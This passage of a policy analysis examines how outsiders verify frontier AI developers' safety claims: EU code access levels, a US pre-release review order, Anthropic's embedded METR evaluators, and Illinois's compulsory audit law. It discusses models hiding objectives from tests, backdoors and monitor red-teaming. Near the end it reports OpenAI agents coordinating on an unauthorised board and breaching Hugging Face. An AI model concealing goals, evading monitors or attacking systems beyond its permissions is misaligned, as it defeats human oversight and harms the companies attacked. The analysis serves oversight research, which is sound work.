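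A long list of signatures would by itself be weak evidence that the Act led companies to sign the Code, because 16 companies also signed the White House commitments, which had no law behind them. The Code's content is better evidence, because signatories agreed to give a regulator unredacted safety reports. The White House commitments included testing by outside experts but did not require such reports. Meta signed those commitments but refused the Code, which suggests a more demanding code can lose companies that will sign an easier one. Still, some signatories already published frameworks and paid for outside tests, and nobody can observe how many would have signed the same text without the Act.

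Splitting the Code into chapters probably helped, because xAI could accept the safety duties while rejecting the copyright ones. An all-or-nothing code might have led it to refuse both. Meta's refusal is a harder problem. The company still has to obey the Act, but outsiders don't know what evidence it gives the AI Office in place of a Model Report, or whether officials hold it to an equally strict standard. If officials accept less from Meta than the Code requires of its rivals, those rivals will have a reason to stop following the Code.

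## Testing by outsiders before release

Even an unredacted Model Report is the developer's own account of its model. External evaluation, in which outsiders test the model, gives a verifier evidence that the developer didn't produce. The EU's code requires external evaluation, with exceptions. Elsewhere it has mostly depended on the developer's consent, so the developer can decide who tests the model, for how long and with what access.

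Test results help determine whether a company kept a promise only if the promise depended on the model's abilities, as when a safety framework requires safeguards once those abilities pass a threshold.

### Who tests, and on what terms

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test unreleased models. CAISI signed new testing agreements with developers in May 2026. Private evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Companies give private evaluators access voluntarily, according to Apollo Research (2026), so a company that dislikes one evaluator's findings could invite another next time.

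The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. It adds that evaluators' results are hard to compare because the field lacks technical standards.

Evaluators have often had to work quickly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

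The terms on which outside testers publish their findings vary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR agreed rules on redaction with the companies and sent them its draft to notify them, but did not ask for their approval. A company could also leave the pilot without this being disclosed (a "silent exit"), so readers can't infer much from which names are missing.

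Outsiders know less about the terms on which the government institutes work. Charnock and colleagues had to reconstruct current practice from published reports, and they warn that evaluators may privately receive different access from what those reports describe.

### Three levels of access

The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. To make the term more specific, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the previous one.

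| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, at least 20 business days | Question it and read its reasoning, including versions without safeguards | The model's standing instructions, the sensitive topics in its training data, how its safeguards perform, and brief statements about internal tests | Whether it has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
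| AL2, at least 20 business days | Train it further on their own data and see how likely it thought each possible next word was | How the company ran its own tests and set up the model for use | How capable it is, with more confidence, and whether its safeguards survive targeted attacks |
| AL3, more than 20 business days | Inspect and alter its internal calculations | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, and rules on staff access | Whether the company's reported results hold up, and whether the model has abilities that ordinary questioning misses |

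The second level helps because questioning a model is an inefficient way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who makes 500 attempts in a week has about a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. Four weeks at the same pace would reduce that chance to about 14%. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its words may be able to estimate the rate without waiting for a dangerous answer to appear.

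The three levels also differ in how much the evaluator has to take on trust. At AL1, the company may simply state whether its internal results agree with the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR. Such a statement is useful but isn't verification. An evaluator at AL3 could read the internal test reports to check whether the company had run the tests it promised.

More of one kind of access can't fully make up for a lack of another. Even a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). An evaluator with only a week can make little use of thousands of pages of documents.

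Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now without much risk to their security. They knew of no company that had given outside evaluators full access to the internals of a model whose weights it keeps private. Their levels are a proposal, and the claim that the EU's code requires at least AL1 is their interpretation, not the Commission's. AL1 would still be a large change from the week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

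### Thirty days of government review

Longer tests can delay a release, and the US government has so far been unwilling to ask for much delay. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets developers volunteer their most advanced models for a national security review of up to 30 days before release, while an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he disliked the earlier text. He said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order he later signed. According to O'Brien, some people in the industry had expected a longer review.

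The signed version's 30 days include about 21 working days, slightly more than the EU's code suggests for an evaluation, so officials still have enough time for serious tests if they receive the model at the start. Ninety days would have given them about 64. For a company that finishes a major model every four months, a 90-day wait would take up three-quarters of the time between releases, and a 30-day wait would take up a quarter. The wait would add less delay if the company used it for work it had to do anyway.

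The review is narrower than a general safety test. The White House said it was for "cutting-edge cyber models" and that the government was not overseeing all new models. The director of the National Security Agency leads the decision on which models qualify. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the voluntary approach but worried that this much discretion would let the government use the review against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic.

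The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In a letter sent on 9 September 2026 by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it. The signatories ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but wanted the standards, requirements and procedures made public. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules.

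Secrecy also makes the order's effect hard to judge. The signatories wrote that the process includes the power to deny or restrict public access to a model, but the White House presents it as voluntary. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell what happens if officials find a serious problem on day 29 and the company wants to release the model anyway. Publishing the procedure would answer that question without revealing any model's weaknesses.

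### Secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. Someone who can read the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out details of its design, and someone who can switch off its safeguards could misuse it. An evaluator who works with several companies may also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

Attackers could steal secrets from the evaluator as well. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for paid access to public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

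METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to limit leaks. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a test loses much of its value once the developer knows what is in it. A company could train its model on the questions, or similar ones, and raise the score without making the model safer. This can also happen by accident if test questions end up in the training data.

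Companies can protect their models by having evaluators work through a controlled connection or on company premises, which keeps the model weights in the company's hands. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and logs of everything an evaluator does. These logs protect the developer, but they also reveal the evaluator's test. The European Commission can have logging turned off when it examines a model, but a private evaluator would have to negotiate for that. Secure hardware could in principle run a private test on a private model and reveal only the result, but it does not yet work well enough for the largest models.

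### What a model's behaviour can't establish

Evaluators can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. It will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but users may find ways to make it perform much better. The test result is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do.

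Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests work well for limited questions, such as whether a model is biased or can perform a particular task. But they argue that these tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested produces the same test results as one that has none. The concern is realistic because frontier models can often recognise when they are being tested, as Joe O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*.

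The argument is sound for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but a less capable model might reveal it by mistake. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective.

| Share of hidden objectives the test would catch | Chance that a model has one after it passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 40% | About 6% |
| 90% | About 1% |

A good test would therefore provide real evidence, though never proof. However, nobody knows which row applies, because evaluators can't count the hidden objectives they have missed. They can plant objectives in models and see how often their tests find them, but an objective that arises by accident may be harder to find than a planted one.

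Seth and Sankarapu are less convincing about what governance rules require. California's SB 53, for example, doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. They also wrongly suggest that the law has no civil penalties. They compared 21 laws and other governance documents but checked only four against the original legal text. Their warning applies better to companies and officials who treat a passed test as proof of safety.

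One proposal is to add evidence from inside the model, for example by using a probe, a simple program trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal calculations. In one study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 91% of the flagged responses would be honest. Probes also need access to the model's internal calculations, which outside evaluators rarely get.

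In another study, teams competed to uncover a model's hidden objectives, and those with tools for examining its internals did much better than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data. Because that team lacked both, the result is clearer evidence for deeper access in general than for any one method.

Seth and Sankarapu concede that evidence from inside a model could be fragile too, since a probe can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. They would therefore accept a claim only if three kinds of evidence agreed: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the pass marks in advance, and the verifier would publish the outcome whether or not the claim held up. The full procedure isn't yet practical for the largest models. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their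 position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely detected hidden objectives from behaviour alone.

Another approach is to assume that a model might have a hidden objective and test whether the company's controls would stop the model from pursuing it. Outsiders can already do this. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents in early 2026, and that two people, one each from METR and Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI later in the year. Both exercises found new weaknesses. They could not establish that the controls would stop every attack, but each weakness was specific enough for the company to fix and an outsider to recheck.

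### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic went further in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Their job would include verifying whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments. He called on every frontier developer to do the same and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

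The first evaluators Anthropic announced came from Accenture, a consulting firm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that METR's staff had also begun work. It said it was also using SecureBio as an evaluator and had held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

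Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. This arrangement protects Anthropic's secrets but gives up some of its deniability, as do the confidential reports under the EU's code.

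METR's reviews of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research show how much this access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August 2026 with what it told METR. The public report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR used figures in that version to calculate that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

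Anthropic's public statement was not false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it left out an important doubt. METR found the omission because it could read the private report, and no test of the model would have revealed it.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is much closer to verification than an ordinary evaluation, because METR was checking how a company had applied its own rule. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months later, so it could correct the record but not affect what Anthropic did in July.

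The public has to trust METR for much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say when a finding depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

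In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. She also thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence. Publishing it would also let developers copy one another's safety methods. But evidence detailed enough for that can reveal how a company builds its models, which Anthropic wanted to keep from its rivals.

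*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger Gyges says it won't, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties.

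These ties do not seem to have stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the staff survey the company relied on. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. But METR judged the risk to be low in the later review, so the arrangement has not yet been tested by a finding that would force Anthropic to delay a valuable model.

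Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. Anthropic can end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its supervisors, and METR can't stop a release or compel the company to hand over a document. Its power comes from what it may publish. Anthropic could strengthen the arrangement by committing to a fixed term, outside funding and a public explanation if it ended the access early. It would lose some flexibility, but the evaluators would have less to fear from reporting bad news.

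## Illinois's compulsory audits, and what an audit can establish

METR can read Anthropic's private reports only because Anthropic lets it. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to open their records to an outside auditor every year. A third-party audit examines a company's practices, records and models against stated criteria.

### What an auditor examines besides the model

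Suppose a company promises that a safety committee will approve each model before employees use it. An auditor can ask for the minutes, check that the committee met before employees got access, and ask the members what they discussed. Testing the model can't establish whether the meeting happened.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between testing a developer's safety claim with new methods and confirming how the developer reached that claim, for instance by repeating some of its tests. An audit extends this second kind of check to the company's security, decisions and internal use of its models.

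In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the company's risks. The company might have a riskier internal version of a well-guarded public model. It might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still do harm once other software links many of its actions. Even if the public product is well guarded, a thief who steals poorly secured model weights could run the model with no safeguards.

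An auditor would therefore also examine computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Records of how a company divides its computing power could reveal an undisclosed training run. Such records would also have shown how much compute OpenAI's Superalignment team received.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends three weeks with a model learns much less than one who spends a year inside the company, but both can publish a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) it provides, so that readers know how far to rely on it. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

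| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Questioning several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
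| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Deeper access to models, samples of training logs, compute and decision records, and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | The internals of all models, all relevant staff and decisions, and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself, and tampered hardware |
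| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-year if companies invested in protecting their secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure of both dates. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They also suggest embedded auditors as a simple way to provide the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 needs. Anthropic began a version of this in September.

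The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for checking a company's promises. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, so the audit verifies little about how the company behaves. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but examines only a sample of it.

Suppose a company made 60 release decisions in a year and skipped a required review in three of them. An auditor who picks 10 decisions at random has about a 43% chance of finding at least one of the three. Picking 30 raises the chance to about 88%. But no sample will find them if the company leaves all three off the list it gives the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest detecting such omissions by accounting for all the company's computing power and paying rewards to employees who report them.

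### Reviewing one promise from start to finish

An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety framework without judging whether the framework is any good. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues) calls the first task a compliance review and the second an adequacy review. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission compliance reviews when the paper appeared in May 2025.

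Whoever plans a compliance review must decide who conducts it, what evidence the reviewers see, how they turn the company's promises into checks, what the company publishes, whether a bad result delays anything, and how often to repeat the review.

How much a reviewer can find out depends largely on the evidence. Organisation charts and board minutes are easy to share but mostly describe how the company intends to work. Internal reports and approval emails show whether a procedure exists. To find out whether employees use it, the reviewer can interview them and follow one task from beginning to end. System logs and tests of live systems are the most direct evidence of technical safeguards, but they can expose the most secrets.

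No type of reviewer has all the necessary skills. The paper rates the four largest accounting firms highly for compliance work and for handling secrets, but low for knowledge of AI. Model evaluators such as METR know AI well but had never done a compliance review, so the paper suggests combining the two. Anthropic's first announced evaluator is Accenture. The paper rates consulting firms, including Accenture, low on both AI knowledge and compliance reviews, so the quality of the evaluation depends heavily on the people Accenture assigned.

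One of the paper's mock commitments is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. It is hard to judge whether a company has kept a commitment to accuracy, so the paper splits it into five controls, specific actions that a reviewer can mark yes or no. The evidence and findings below are invented, for a company that made six releases in the year.

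| Control | Documents requested | Person interviewed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two employees monitor the safety case | Organisation chart and job descriptions | Both monitors | Yes |
| The on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents | The procedure and recent incident tickets | An engineer who had used it | Yes |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | A sample of complaints and responses | A product manager | Yes |
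| Staff review possible threats every quarter | Four dated reports | The employee who runs the reviews | No, staff completed three |
| Staff meet about the safety case after each release | Calendar entries and minutes | A monitor and a release manager | No, they met after five of six releases |

The reviewer needs the interviews and minutes because the company's calendar might list all six meetings even though staff cancelled one to meet a deadline. The reviewer would send the company a draft so that it could correct factual errors, perhaps by finding a missing set of minutes. The final report would record two lapses, the company's explanation and a recommendation, such as delaying the next release until the overdue threat review is complete.

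The company might announce only that a review took place, publish a summary that mentions the lapses, or publish the detailed report, including plans to fix them. Even the detailed report could leave out the contents of the safety case, because readers can learn that a meeting never happened without seeing those contents.

A perfect score wouldn't show that the safety case was right, since employees could meet on schedule and approve a bad argument. The wording of the promise also limits the review. Google DeepMind used to promise that its safety case "will be updated", which a reviewer could have split into controls like these. The company now says it may update the safety case "if deemed necessary", and almost anything the staff did would satisfy that.

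### What Illinois's law requires

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind, after California and New York, and the first to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

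Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. From 2027 these companies must also file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, which California does not do. The list would still omit a developer that wrongly thinks it is exempt.

A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

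The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that covers safety frameworks, reports about new models, summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements. That section requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor must check whether the company did what it promised as well as whether it produced the required documents. The required audit does not cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

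The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid notes and copies. The Act doesn't mention interviews or access to models. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a company that wanted a narrow audit would have grounds to object.

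The auditor's report must describe whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with a summary, after redactions to protect trade secrets and security. The Act guarantees even state officials only a redacted copy. The company must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

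The paper on compliance reviews sets out a range from minimalist to comprehensive options, and Illinois falls at different points on it.

| Choice | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review | Illinois's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with several specialists | Any independent third party with the required competence |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents | Also procedures, interviews, logs and tests | All materials reasonably necessary |
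| Standard | The framework as written | A detailed set of controls | The framework and the Act's own duties |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | A summary, with details for selected readers | A summary and the redacted report |
| After a bad result | No delay | Some work waits until the company fixes key problems | No automatic delay, but a possible fine |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every year |

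A company that fails to get an audit, or violates its framework, can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum fine for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost, so it would not deter a company that cared a lot about protecting its secrets. Such a company would probably worry more about openly breaking the law than about the fine.

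The audit could make Illinois's law easier to enforce than California's, because an auditor who reports a material deviation gives the Attorney General a reason to investigate.

A company may instead follow a federal law or guidance document, but the state can accept one only if its audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. This condition would not protect Illinois's audits if Congress overrode state AI laws altogether.

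### Who supported and opposed the audits

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, and a trade organisation representing other AI companies opposed it, according to a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately respond to the reporters.

*Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), testimony to legislators from the trade association NetChoice, called the audit requirement "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". It also complained that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human oversight". That criticism only partly fits the bill that passed, which uses "meaningful human oversight" in its definition of a catastrophic risk but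 does not use "unreasonable catastrophic risk" in its sections on frameworks, audits or penalties.

NetChoice could have made a better argument about the vagueness of companies' own frameworks, which auditors also have to apply. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of vague commitments can become box-ticking, and suggest that reviewers list each promise that was too unclear to check. Illinois doesn't require such a list, but an auditor could include one when describing the audit's methods.

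OpenAI supported the law even though it had lobbied against SB 53 and objected to separate state rules. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists urged Illinois legislators towards a "de facto" national standard. A law that closely follows California's and New York's is easier for a national company to obey than a new one. Pritzker also wanted national rules, and said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

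The audit was still a real addition, and OpenAI and Anthropic accepted it. Both already worked with outside evaluators, so they may have expected it to cost them less than it would cost their competitors. The law also gave them about 18 months to prepare and let them choose the auditor.

### Finding enough qualified auditors

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Auditors don't need a licence or the state's approval.

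Other state bills have tried to settle who may audit AI developers. California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. That would make auditors easier to trace, but enrolment alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, went further and proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Virginia's HB 797 concerns a similar arrangement, with independent verification organisations. Both approaches would depend heavily on whether state officials could recognise a good auditor.

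Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time evaluating frontier AI safety at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. SB 315 bars an auditing firm and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. For individual team members, it requires only that the report disclose their conflicts. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares directly in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they hold.

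The shortage looks more manageable for limited audits. If ten developers each needed eight people for three months, the work would take the equivalent of 20 people working full-time for a year. Large accounting firms, security testers and universities could supply some of these people. But everyone would be competing for the same few frontier AI specialists, and developers that joined the 2026 White House accord have promised to hire auditors even sooner.

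Unlike the EU's code, Illinois's law makes no exception for a company that searches and finds nobody qualified. That stops a company from using a half-hearted search as an excuse, but in a real shortage of auditors it may have to hire a poor one or break the law. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that requiring too many audits too soon could encourage auditors to churn out bad ones. They propose two measures that Illinois's law lacks, accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect their work, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

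### Audits that arrive after the release

A yearly audit is slow for companies that change their models every few weeks. If a company broke its framework in January 2028, the public might not learn of it until 2029, when the model involved could already be out of use.

This delay matters more for preventing harm than for establishing whether a company kept its commitments. An audit published in 2029 can still show that a committee didn't meet in 2028, and a company that expects the audit has a reason to hold the meeting. A finding about the model itself, such as that its safeguards block dangerous requests, goes out of date much faster, because it may stop being true as soon as the company adjusts a filter.

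Brundage and colleagues therefore propose checking slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically. Each audit conclusion would state which model and settings it covered, and would expire when either changed materially. Illinois requires only the yearly audit, but a developer could agree to more.

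Fixed dates also let employees behave well only just before the audit. Tying audits to releases would make this useful, because staff would be most careful when a new model was about to reach users. But it could delay the release, which is the burden companies are most likely to resist.

### Protecting secrets from the auditor

Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about a dozen a year. The figure isn't limited to auditors, so it shows that outsiders can cause leaks but gives little indication of how often auditors do.

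A company can reduce the danger by vetting auditors, recording which files they open and dividing sensitive material among them. Illinois's rules allow stricter precautions, but these can weaken the audit. An auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to document the evidence, which makes the conclusion hard for another auditor to check. Keeping the auditor's notes in a locked room at the company would protect its secrets nearly as well and preserve that record.

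Employees may withhold information from an auditor because they fear retaliation or own shares that would lose value if a launch were delayed. Private interviews help if employees believe the auditor won't reveal who said what. The company's lawyers may also worry that if an audit uncovers a danger and the company ignores it, a court could treat the report as evidence of negligence.

### Auditors paid by the companies they judge

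Illinois forbids a developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result, but the developer still decides whom to hire next year. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five more years. If a critical report makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, publishing it costs the auditor an average of $2 million in future fees.

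A firm that audits many companies has less to fear from losing one client, and a good reputation can bring in new ones. Making the lead auditor sign the report should also help, since Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures have improved financial audits. Illinois adopted that requirement, but not their proposals for a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, or for a strict separation between auditing and other services such as consulting.

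Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay auditors instead. Insurers seem promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about how well such arrangements work and did not recommend any of them. A trial in Gujarat, India, did test what happened when factories no longer chose and paid their own pollution auditors.

### Rewards for accepting an audit

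Governments could also encourage audits without making them compulsory. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments demand audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. Developers that refused would lose those sales, but the policy would give no incentive to developers that don't sell to governments.

Insurance could create similar pressure. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from ordinary policies, while others sell special cover for it. If audits helped insurers judge the risk, businesses might prefer audited models because they would be easier or cheaper to insure. Brundage and colleagues think insurance fits the everyday risks of using AI better than the very uncertain risks of developing it. Insurance may therefore be least useful for verifying promises about catastrophes, the main subject of safety frameworks.

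A legal safe harbour protects people from some lawsuits or penalties if they meet certain conditions. Auditors may need one because a company with far more money than they have could sue them over an honest but damaging report. Brundage and colleagues support limited protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

Protecting developers from lawsuits is more controversial. As introduced, SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. This could be a powerful incentive to get certified, but it would also weaken the threat of being sued, which gives companies a reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. In April, a month before SB 315 passed, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and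 Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the main supporters of Illinois's audits were divided over liability for AI catastrophes. The Act avoids the issue by leaving existing legal claims as they were, so a clean audit gives a company no immunity.

Nobody has yet shown that any of these rewards leads frontier developers to accept full safety audits. Brundage and colleagues said that no such audits existed in January 2026. The closest evidence comes from ordinary information security. Anthropic holds an outside certification for its security management, OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls, and both share some details with selected parties under confidentiality agreements. Demand from business customers probably helped, because companies commonly advertise such certificates to them. But security auditors work from established standards and don't normally examine whether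 a company was right to release a model.

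## The 2026 White House accord: a voluntary promise to hire auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that outside auditors would assess their safety controls. They were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. No law required this, and Illinois's compulsory audits don't start until 2028.

### From the Hugging Face breach to the White House

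The accord followed a series of security failures at companies that signed it, including the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that OpenAI was testing the models with reduced safeguards, and that the models also broke into at least one other company. Many copies of the models were working at once as agents, which can take a long series of actions without human direction. METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot".

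The breach prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found three break-ins it had not noticed. It had left the test environments open to the internet "due to a misunderstanding". By the end of September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

The law firm Gerstein Harrow and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also sued OpenAI, filing a class action in San Francisco alleging that the breach violated California's computer-crime law. They argue that the models' autonomy is no defence, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They sued before California's Attorney General, who filed a suit in November.

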